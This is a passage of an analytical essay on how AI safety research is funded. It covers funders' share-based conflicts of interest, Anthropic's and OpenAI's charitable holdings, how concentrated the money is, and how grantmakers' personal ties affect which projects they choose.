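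The essay's best example is SaferAI, a nonprofit that Tallinn funds. SaferAI scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria for managing risk, and Anthropic consistently comes first. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the method. But SaferAI publishes its method and has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may manage risk better than its rivals, or SaferAI may be scoring it leniently, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. The essay's complaint is that SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy.

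Funders and AI companies also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who once approved Open Philanthropy's grants, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since then. It says nothing would prevent him from doing so, but does not show that this claim is based on Coefficient's internal rules. Former colleagues who respect his opinion of Anthropic could still be influenced by it without his asking for anything.

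### When company shares become charity

The OpenAI Foundation would find it much harder to sell its AI holdings than a donor with a few shares would, because its fortune consists largely of a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI. It has three programmes, for curing diseases, civil society and what it calls AI resilience. The resilience programme supports "practical technical solutions", which seems to leave little room for campaigns to limit what OpenAI may build. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. He knows the field well enough to challenge its staff, but the foundation's wealth will still depend on OpenAI.

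Anthropic's giving involves more people. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5tn. A month earlier, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* described the company's plan for its own fund, which would get 5% of the shares and, if the board agreed, a further 2% each time the company's value rose by half. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* added that stockholders had to approve the plan. The fund had received nearly 850 million shares by the listing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

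The founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Employees can also pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of the employees take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The table gives the estimated sums, using TechCrunch's figures for the first three rows and the $83 listing price for the last.

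| Source | Estimated value | How firm it is | When most of it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | Anthropic has yet to publish the fund's rules |
| Company match | $53bn | Anthropic has reserved shares for pledges made before 30 September | As employees give |
| Employees' gifts | $23bn | Depends on employees keeping their pledges | Spring 2027 |
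| Founders' gifts | $112bn | A promise, apparently without legal force | Late 2027 |

The company match is the firmest of these commitments, because Anthropic's stock market filing describes it as an obligation, and the company has set aside more than 550 million shares to meet it. Anthropic owes the match only if employees make their gifts. The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so American law does not require it to pay out a share of its assets each year or publish its grants, as a private foundation must. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance, but until it does, outsiders cannot tell how independent the fund's grantmakers will be.

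The dates come from the lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling all their shares at once. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, using the prospectus, describes later releases. The largest, of up to 3bn shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. KSL reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The founders cannot sell most of theirs for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

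Employees who want to sell first and donate the cash face a further delay. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that, after two early opportunities to sell, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Gifts may also go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the money back, but a charity may wait years to receive any of it.

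The four sources are worth about $268bn in total on paper. Only part of that will go to AI safety, since the likely donors also care about global health and animals, and the fund's first commitment was $200m for studying the effect of AI on workers. But if 5% went to AI safety over ten years, that would be more than $1.3bn a year, compared with the roughly $1bn that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 across all its AI safety work. Anthropic's shares could therefore become the field's largest source of money.

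The employees with the longest ties to the company will direct most of the donated money and its match. TechCrunch's estimate of the match is 2.3 times its estimate of the gifts. With a match of three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for the rest, this implies that longer-serving staff pledged about 65% of the gifts. If each match follows the employee's choice of charity, longer-serving staff will direct about 79% of the combined money.

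### Influence without instructions

These donors can influence the field by choosing which topics to fund, without telling researchers what to say. In her interview with Forbes India, Tuna compared AI with nuclear power and regretted that early accidents led to rules that all but ended the industry in the United States. She wants careful regulation that prevents accidents and leaves room for progress. A funder with this outlook would naturally prefer research on making AI systems safe to a campaign to stop their development, whether or not she owned any shares.

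The effect of the shares is hard to isolate, because the same belief could lead a donor to invest and to make grants without the investment influencing the grants. Someone who thought in 2021 that a careful company could make AI safer had a reason to invest in Anthropic, and that belief is a reason to fund technical safety research today. Critics would reply that the investment makes the belief harder to give up, because a donor who changed her mind about Anthropic would have to admit that she helped to build it.

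Company preferences can also affect research that no company pays for. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, a small group that built tools for safety researchers. Coefficient declined its founder's request for $1m, and AI companies then released similar features. His case suggests that outside groups may contribute most by working on things companies have no commercial reason to build. But a founder who hopes for company credits or data has a reason to choose projects close to what the companies are already doing.

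METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, looked for money outside the usual funders. Its predecessor received about $1.5m from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations that are not regular AI safety funders, according to the essay. This protects METR if one donor dislikes its findings, but METR still needs a company's permission to test a model before its release. No law obliges a company to let METR test anything, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to cooperate on the next.

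Fear of losing money can make researchers censor themselves even if the risk is small. If a harsh report has a 5% chance of costing a group a $10m renewal, its expected cost is $500,000, which may be more than the group spent on the research. A nonprofit's income can also be very uneven. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10m in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9m. Its donors had not necessarily left, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Redwood still had $6.5m, enough for about two more years at the same rate of spending. But its staff would have known that they needed a large new grant before the money ran out.

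Researchers also think about their next job. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A young safety researcher who hopes to join Anthropic or OpenAI may hesitate to criticize either one in public. But finding a serious flaw in a company's model is a good way to impress its safety team, so the hope of a job would probably discourage political criticism more than technical criticism. This would be true even if every grant came from a funder with no shares in AI companies.

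These pressures could change the field even if no researcher gave in to them. The essay describes a cycle in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they donate to groups that judge those companies. Groups whose work suits the donors survive, and others close. This is plausible, but it requires the donors to agree. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public, and some may well fund campaigns that their employer dislikes.

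### What defenders reply

Funders' first answer is that they are open about their interests. Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, Tallinn's investment and Karnofsky's marriage are all public, so critics have been able to write about them. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and a reader who learns that Tallinn funds SaferAI still does not know whether to lower the score SaferAI gives Anthropic, or by how much. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares the field with drug testing, where rules require researchers to disclose such ties and independent boards review their work. No regulator requires either in AI safety.

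Separate evaluators reduce the conflict of interest more than disclosure does, because they take the decision away from the person who holds the shares. Their independence depends on who appoints them and whether that person can replace them. The UK AI Security Institute can ignore OpenAI's wishes fairly safely, since most of the Alignment Project's money comes from other funders. An evaluator whom a funder appoints for one round at a time is less independent.

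Defenders also point to critics who still get funded, such as Redwood Research, which examines AI companies' failures and investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan put Coefficient's grant to Redwood at $36m, which may be one year's share of the more than $70m over two years that Coefficient has announced. Either amount is many times what Redwood spent in 2024. But OpenAI is an easier target for these funders than Anthropic, and it invited the investigators in, which is different from a funder paying for scrutiny that the company did not want.

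Besides technical research, Tuna and Moskovitz's grants support policy advocacy and even lobbying to make AI companies act more safely, according to Forbes India. Rules that result from this work could reduce the value of their Anthropic stake, though strict rules might hurt Anthropic's rivals more. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. This prevents Anthropic from using the fund to buy political influence for itself, but it also keeps the fund from paying anyone to lobby for stricter laws.

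Defenders' last reply is that if the field refused all money from people who own AI shares, it would lose funding that nobody else is ready to replace. Humanity AI, which ten American foundations including Ford and MacArthur launched in October 2025, is one test of this claim. The foundations plan to spend $500m over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That is $100m a year, compared with the $351m that Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

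Other money exists, but there is less of it and most of it has a different purpose. Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. A group that studies whether an AI system might deceive its developers could perhaps apply under security. Some of the foundations owe their wealth to earlier technology companies, such as Hewlett-Packard and eBay, but this gives them much less reason to protect Anthropic or OpenAI.

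### Company-funded papers

Gnewuch and Ruas measured the influence of company money on AI research in general. They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. Most of the analysis covers 2018 to 2022. They identified the companies among 78,333 funder names by checking the common names by hand and matching the rare ones by computer. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

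| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas's headline comparison, that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact against 4% and 2% of the others, overstates the gap. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number $h$ for which $h$ of the papers have at least $h$ citations each, and dividing it by the number of papers favours small groups. For example, ten papers with ten citations each would score 100%, but twenty such papers would score 50%, because both groups have an index of 10.

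Funding type explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Companies may also choose researchers who were already successful, and they pay for widely cited tools such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta. A study of citations alone can't separate these explanations from an effect of the money.

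The paper's title also describes company-funded research as more insular, but the results are mixed. Company-funded papers cited one another 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. The equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded ones. Company-funded papers, however, drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones.

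The study doesn't measure the effect of safety grants. Its papers cover all of AI and run only to 2022, before the AI Safety Fund existed. Its database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Above all, citations measure attention, and a paper that exposed a company's mistakes could receive as much as one that praised it. Still, the study makes it plausible that company money goes to work that other researchers notice. If that also holds in AI safety, any bias in the choice of topics would matter more than the number of grants suggests.

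### Comparing what grantees publish

A more direct test would look at whether grantees treat the companies their funders own differently from other companies. Readers could score published reports for how harshly they judge Anthropic and OpenAI, with the company names removed where possible. Harsher treatment of OpenAI would not prove bias, because OpenAI may deserve it. The test therefore needs a second set of groups whose funders own no Anthropic shares. If $O$ and $A$ are the average harshness towards OpenAI and Anthropic, $F$ stands for groups with a funder who owns Anthropic shares and $N$ for groups without one, the measure is

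$$D=(O_F-A_F)-(O_N-A_N)$$

Suppose groups with such a funder score 6 for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic, while the other groups score 5.5 and 4.5. The gaps are 2 and 1, so $D$ is 2 - 1 = 1. The groups without the tie also judge OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, which accounts for half of the 2-point gap. The other half might come from the funding.

It might also come from how groups and funders find each other, since people who already admire Anthropic may be more likely to seek money from its investors. To help address this, researchers could follow the same groups over time and compare what they published before 2027 with what they publish after the first large gifts from Anthropic's employees. They would also have to ask about projects that groups dropped, because projects dropped through self-censorship leave no report to score.

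Neither the citation study nor SaferAI's ratings include this comparison. SaferAI's ratings could be used in one if raters without ties to Anthropic's investors scored the same twelve companies on the same 65 criteria. If they also put Anthropic first by a similar margin, there would be much less reason to suspect that Tallinn's money influenced the ratings.

### What happens if AI shares fall

Even funders with no wish to protect AI companies have a problem if their wealth depends on those companies. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add $40bn a year to American philanthropy, an estimate that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

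The sums involved can change quickly. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on the day of the listing and fell as low as $80.01 the following Tuesday. Over those five days the Public Benefit Fund's holding lost about $30bn on paper, more than three times the roughly $8bn that Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. On the Friday, according to Gulf News, shares in Nvidia and several other companies that supply the AI industry also fell. One day is weak evidence that these shares usually move together, but investors in these companies are counting on much the same future for AI.

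Having many funders gives little protection if they all lose money together. Suppose $n$ funders have equal budgets that vary by the same amount, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. Their total then varies as much as if there were only

$$N_{\text{risk}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent funders. Ten unrelated funders count as ten. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.8, and with 0.8 as only 1.2.

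A crash in AI shares would also change who decides what gets funded. Suppose one funder gives $500m a year and has 10% of its wealth in AI shares, a second gives $400m and has all of its wealth in them, and a third gives $100m and has half. If AI shares lose 60% of their value and each funder's budget falls in proportion to its wealth, the three give $470m, $160m and $70m. The total falls by 30%, and the first funder's share of it rises from 50% to 67%. Groups that lost funding would then depend more on the first funder.

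It is unclear how well this describes Tallinn and Moskovitz, though Austin Chen suspects that much of their wealth is tied to AI. On the rough figures above, Anthropic was only about 12% of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth at the listing, but their holdings in Meta, Facebook's parent company, would probably also lose value in an AI crash. Tallinn's wealth includes cryptocurrency, which can crash for reasons unrelated to AI. A foundation can also spend from its reserves in a bad year, so its grants need not fall as fast as its investments.

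Safety funders may still have good reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, and funders will have the most money when the danger is greatest. If progress stalls, they will lose money when the field needs less of it. This hedge works less well if the shares fall because of a serious accident, or because governments discover that the companies have been careless. Funders would then lose money just when demand for independent investigators was highest.

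## How concentrated the money is, and which work and people receive it

The larger a funder's share of the money, the more its tastes or interests can shape the field. In its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund estimates what eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026, often guessing from public information. The table shows the August 2026 edition's estimates in millions of dollars. Manifund revises the bulletin regularly, so some of the expected amounts may have changed.

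| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
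| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient gave $400m of the $554m in 2025, or 72%. Dividing the square of the total by the sum of the squared amounts gives the effective number of funders:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{554^2}{400^2+60^2+35^2+30^2+10^2+10^2+6^2+3^2}\approx 1.8$$

Eight funders gave money that year, yet the field was slightly more concentrated than it would have been with two funders giving half each.

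If every funder gave what Manifund expects in 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to 56% and the effective number of funders would rise to 2.6. Money from other funders would grow fivefold, from $154m to $780m, so a group that Coefficient turned down would have much more to apply for. But $250m of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application route for AI safety work and only about two staff in the area. Each would be responsible for about $125m, compared with about $14m per staff member at Coefficient.

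The expected fall in concentration depends mainly on estimates for two funders. Longview's running total grew by $177m in the first half of 2026, and Manifund doubled that to estimate the full year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130m in grants by the summer. If neither gave any more and every other funder gave as much as expected, Coefficient's share would be 67% and the effective number of funders would be 2.1.

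### How far to trust these figures

Manifund's $400m figure for Coefficient comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, so it leaves out grants that Coefficient does not publish. Coefficient's own total for 2025 was $351m, but it covers a somewhat different set of work. With that total, Coefficient's share would be 70% and the effective number would be 2.0.

The table also leaves out governments and many small donors. If it misses ten funders who gave $10m each, Coefficient's share would still be 61% and the effective number of funders would be 2.6. If the missing $100m were Coefficient's own unpublished grants instead, its share would be 76% and the effective number 1.7.

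The table's other faults matter less. The amounts for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund may belong to either 2025 or 2026, but moving both to 2026 would only change that year's effective number from 2.6 to 2.7. Some money appears twice, for example when the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes a grant through Manifund. The table also includes some work outside AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35m covers biosecurity, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

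These figures show which organisations move the money, not whose money it is. Longview mostly advises other people on their giving, so its $60m comes from several donors. Dustin Moskovitz's money, by contrast, reaches the field in 2026 through both Coefficient and Lightcone Commons.

Concentration also depends on how much an applicant needs. Four of the funders have a published or estimated number of grants for 2025. Coefficient made 39% of those grants and gave 89% of the money, while Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient with $6m. By number of grants, the effective number of funders among these four is 2.9. The average grant was about $1.8m at Coefficient, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $370,000 at Schmidt Sciences and $26,000 at Manifund. Someone who needs $10,000 for a project can apply to any of Manifund's regrantors, but an organisation that needs $20m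 a year has very few possible funders, because only four in the table gave that much in total in 2025.

### The largest grants and the typical ones

Coefficient's $160m for Resolution is more than all the other funders in the table gave in 2025, although it is a commitment rather than one year's spending. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is firm, and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. It will also pass on a small part of the money to other alignment researchers and to services it shares with them.

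Coefficient Giving committed $352m to AI safety in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total at least $298m, about 30% of what it expected to commit that year. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20m date from 2026. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and Jacob Tsimerman's $10m took 12 days. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

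Large grants were less important to the funder's growth in earlier years. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants, found no trend in grant size over time, with a grant's date explaining only 0.4% of the variation. Total giving rose by about $9m a year from 2015 to 2021, but seven annual totals are too few to rule out chance. Grant sizes were already very uneven. They fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most grants are modest and a few are very large, so the average can be far above the median.

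The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund publish enough detail to compare their typical grants with their largest. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant its regrantors made between April 2025 and June 2026.

| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | Manifund regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Grants listed | 88 | 146 |
| Total | $34.3m | $2.0m |
| Median | $240,500 | $6,500 |
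| Largest | $2,035,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of the ten largest | 38% | 43% |

Resolution's grant is about 665 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's median grant, but the money within the fund's own round was fairly spread out. The effective number of recipients was about 43, or 39 if closely linked organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and its action fund, count as one. Each evaluator in the S-process can favour different recipients, so the method should produce a spread like this.

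Recipients may not get all of that money. About $9.7m of the $34.3m, or 28%, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Pledges made up $1,392,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced the scheme in 2025, partly so that groups would depend on it less, and applicants who accepted pledges were evaluated more favorably. Matching should widen a group's support, but it suits groups that already have donors to approach. A new project that only one speculator has heard of may struggle to claim its match.

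Manifund's regrantors funded some projects that would be unlikely to fit a call for academic proposals, including a musical about AI safety ($10,000) and a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI ($100,000). But they also gave a good deal to established groups. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, about 18% of the total. Of the eight projects that received the most from regrantors, at least three belong to organisations that also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list: Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and AI Digest, which the nonprofit Sage runs. One regrantor supported Lightcone partly because it has more trouble than most organisations getting money from the usual funders.

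The five principal supporters that FAR.AI lists in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* probably gave very unequal amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 was about 3% of the $30m, and most of that was a matching pledge. Average-sized grants from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund would add another 3%. If their grants to FAR.AI were anywhere near that size, over nine-tenths of the money came from the other two supporters, Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

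### Which technical work gets funded

An October 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong suggested that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was paying for very little research on how to make AI systems safe. Its author spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's published AI grants, mostly by title. The technical grants for 2024 came to $28m, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Technical grants for other work had fallen from $62m in 2022 to $43m in 2023 and a projected $11m in 2024.

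The author distinguished between "direct" work, meant to make systems safer now, and "investment", such as training researchers or forecasting, which might help later. Most of the money was for investment. The author worried that the field would learn a lot about when dangerous systems were likely to appear but be unable to stop anyone from building them.

A member of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team agreed with most of this in a comment but added some corrections. Many of the grants came from a call for proposals on evaluations. The year had two months to go, and the website did not yet list every grant staff had approved, so $28m was a modest underestimate and not comparable with earlier years' totals. The staff member also disagreed that evaluations do little for safety, arguing that evidence of what a model can do may persuade people to put more effort into safeguards, particularly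 expensive ones.

Even with the first correction, the funder's spending that year on technical work other than evaluations was far below its 2022 level. The author had already scaled up the first ten months to a full year, so the projection missed only the unlisted grants. Even if those had doubled the amount, the fall since 2022 would still have been about 65%. However, starting from 2022 exaggerates the decline, because that was the peak. The public list may also have been quite incomplete, since Coefficient now puts its 2024 total at $168m, six times as much. That total covers a broader range of work, but the gap is large.

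Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation for the low spending. When his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. This could mean that researchers had few good ideas, or that people with good ideas had never been in touch with the funder. Favaloro was building a second team to look for technical grants and expected it to issue an open call.

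Open Philanthropy (2025) kept that call open until 15 April 2025. It had seen many researchers move into safety work over the previous few years and thought there was much left to do. Applicants asked to revise their proposals got three more months to resubmit. New applicants could also apply then, but faced a higher bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the project.

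By late 2026, evaluations almost certainly made up a smaller share of the money than they did in 2024. Resolution works on alignment theory and experiments, and its firm $108m alone is ten times what the 2024 analysis projected for all technical work outside evaluations. Redwood's $70m also supports research that the analysis would probably have counted as direct, such as methods for safely using AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Coefficient, which had admitted expanding its technical grants too slowly, still spends heavily on measurement, and part of Epoch's $68m is for benchmarks.

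These swings result from concentration. In 2024, a call for proposals on evaluations took up most of one funder's technical budget, and because that funder was so large, the call also changed what the field as a whole worked on. If ten funders of equal size had supplied the money, the same call from one of them would have affected a tenth of it.

### What AI companies leave to others

Whether a topic needs philanthropic money depends partly on what AI companies study themselves. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the one category that fitted it best.

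| Topic | Share of company papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Understanding the inner workings of models | 24% |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 13% |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Seven other topics | 14% |

They found no papers on control, which means limiting the damage a model can do if its aims are wrong, or on risks from many AI systems interacting. They then asked whether better reputations, regulation or more useful products would give companies a reason to study the neglected topics later. They expected little growth in three: risks from interacting systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it.

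Evaluations received 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical money in 2024 but made up 11% of the companies' papers, so by this measure its grants did not simply duplicate what companies were doing. However, evaluations were not one of the three gaps. Some funders support work closer to the gaps. For example, Macroscopic funds research on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and Redwood works on control. Delaney and colleagues counted only published papers, so they would have missed any research that companies kept confidential, and their count is now more than two years old.

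### Policy work and other causes

About $29.4m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, or 86%, went to organisations working on AI, according to an outside analysis that classified recipients by their websites. Some groups work on several causes, so the true amount could be anywhere from $28.2m to $30.6m. About $2.6m went to biosecurity, most of it to SecureBio and its SecureDNA project. The rest went to other causes, including forecasting, longevity and fertility. The fund used to spread its money more widely, but part of the shift towards AI happened because several groups it already supported moved into AI work.

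The fund's list partly tests the complaint that funders neglect political advocacy. Four of the recipients that work to change laws, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, received a total of $3.3m, about a tenth of the round. The critic who counted grantmakers' careers would predict that other funders give a smaller share, but testing this would require classifying their grants in the same way.

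Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI development, such as speed limits, off-switches and committees that can veto new systems. Manifund's summaries of the other funders mention no such aims. Those funders may still support some of this work, but a group that wants to slow AI development probably has fewer possible funders than the field as a whole. The effective number of 1.8 does not reflect that difference. The same could be true of any topic that only one or two funders like.

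### Research on people

Two papers from 2026 suggest that AI safety researchers seldom study how AI affects people directly. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The share classified as safety papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

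Some of the contrast comes from the definitions. The study defined ethics papers as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety papers as research on problems such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and it gave each paper only one label. A study of how a chatbot discriminates against Black users would normally have counted as ethics, so a low figure for safety was likely from the start. The finding on automated metrics does not have this problem, because a researcher could study misuse or loss of control by experimenting on people. Neither figure isolates the effect of philanthropic money, because the papers include work funded by companies, universities and governments.

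Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why research with human subjects is scarce. Most agreed that such research was valuable. The obstacles they felt most were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and some described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Researchers with a technical background tended to value this kind of work less and collaborated less with other disciplines.

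The shortage of money for human studies may reflect their cost rather than funders' dislike of the subject. A randomized trial with hundreds of participants costs far more than running a benchmark on a model, so the same grant pays for fewer trials. But if technical researchers value human studies less, and funders rely on those researchers to review proposals, their preferences could make the shortage worse. Bo and colleagues did not survey funders, so they could not test this. They also warned that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than most.

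### Universities, individuals and countries

Universities received very little of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money directly. Cornell, Toronto and Oxford got $582,000 between them in 2025, or 1.7% of the round. The share rises to about 4% if it includes the Oxford China Policy Lab and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley, two university-linked groups that received their money through a charity. John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, researchers whom the fund lists under their own names, received $690,000 between them, each through a charity. This was more than the three universities received.

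This doesn't show that the fund is prejudiced against academics, because its list leaves out rejected applications and we can't tell whether it turned universities away or received few applications from them. Academics can also apply to Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on universities, and they may have less need of a fund that mostly pays for an organisation's general costs.

Few of the fund's recipients are clearly based outside North America and Europe. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, the ILINA Program in Kenya and ALTER in Israel together received about 2% of the round. Manifund's regrantors gave $150,000, about 8% of their money, to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and also paid for travel to a first AI safety conference in New Zealand. All of the Lyptus money came from one regrantor, so the 8% reflects that person's contacts more than the programme as a whole.

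The survey by Bo and colleagues gives a rough idea of where researchers in the wider field live. Of its 93 participants, 47% were in North America and 44% in Europe, which leaves about eight people for the rest of the world. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of one conference, and 71% of participants worked in academia, so the sample probably differs from the people who apply to AI safety funders. If the two groups were similar, a fund that gave 2% of its money to the other continents would be giving them less than their share of researchers. Even then, the comparison would be uncertain because it would rest on only about eight people.

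The grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund give names, amounts and purposes, but not recipients' gender, ethnicity or nationality, or whether they had friends or former colleagues among the people who chose the grants. Readers could look up some of this for 88 organisations, as the critic of grantmakers' careers did for 31 staff, but they would still lack the same information about rejected applicants.

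### What data on refused applicants could show

The only published information about rejected applications is a few totals. The Frontier Model Forum's figures for the AI Safety Fund imply that at most 11% of applications succeeded, compared with 5.7% at grantmaking.ai. These rates don't show which funder was fairer or harder to get money from, because the AI Safety Fund invited specialised technical proposals and its grants averaged more than $450,000, while grantmaking.ai gave about $30,000 per project.

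Even if grantmaking.ai released the background of every applicant, data from a single round would reveal only very large differences in success rates. If half of the round's 581 applicants already belonged to the AI safety community and were twice as likely to succeed as the rest, they would have won 22 of the 33 grants. A study of the round would have only about an even chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. An 80% chance would require about 1,160 applications, or two rounds of that size.

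Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, so a comparable record would have to include people whom staff considered but never contacted. For its open calls, though, Coefficient could publish how many submissions came from people it had already funded and how many of those succeeded, along with the same two counts for everyone else. Outsiders could then make a first estimate of how much a previous grant helps, without Coefficient identifying rejected applicants.

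## Whether personal ties and subjective judgement lead to worse choices

A funder can treat every applicant fairly and still favour people it knows, because it can judge their projects more accurately. In a simple model of this, a funder knows some applicants and not others, and project quality in both groups is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder estimates each project's quality and backs any whose expected quality exceeds 1.

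The funder's information explains 64% of the variance in quality among applicants it knows, perhaps because it has seen them work, but only 25% among strangers. With so little to go on, a sensible funder keeps its estimates for strangers close to the average. An impressive proposal from a stranger may owe something to luck or good editing, so the funder discounts it more than it would a former colleague's. Its estimates therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ for known applicants and $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ for strangers. The shares of each group that clear the bar are

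$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right)=10.6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\Phi\left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right)=2.3\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Known applicants are more than four times as likely to get money, although their projects are no better on average and the bar is the same. Strangers with excellent projects lose the most. In each group, about 16% of projects have a true quality above 1. The funder backs 47% of these if it knows the applicant and 8% if it does not.

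Favouritism means setting a lower bar for friends. If the funder backs friends whose expected quality exceeds 0.8, it funds 15.9% of its friends. A grantmaker who sincerely overrates every friend by 0.2 will make the same grants, so favouritism need not involve dishonesty.

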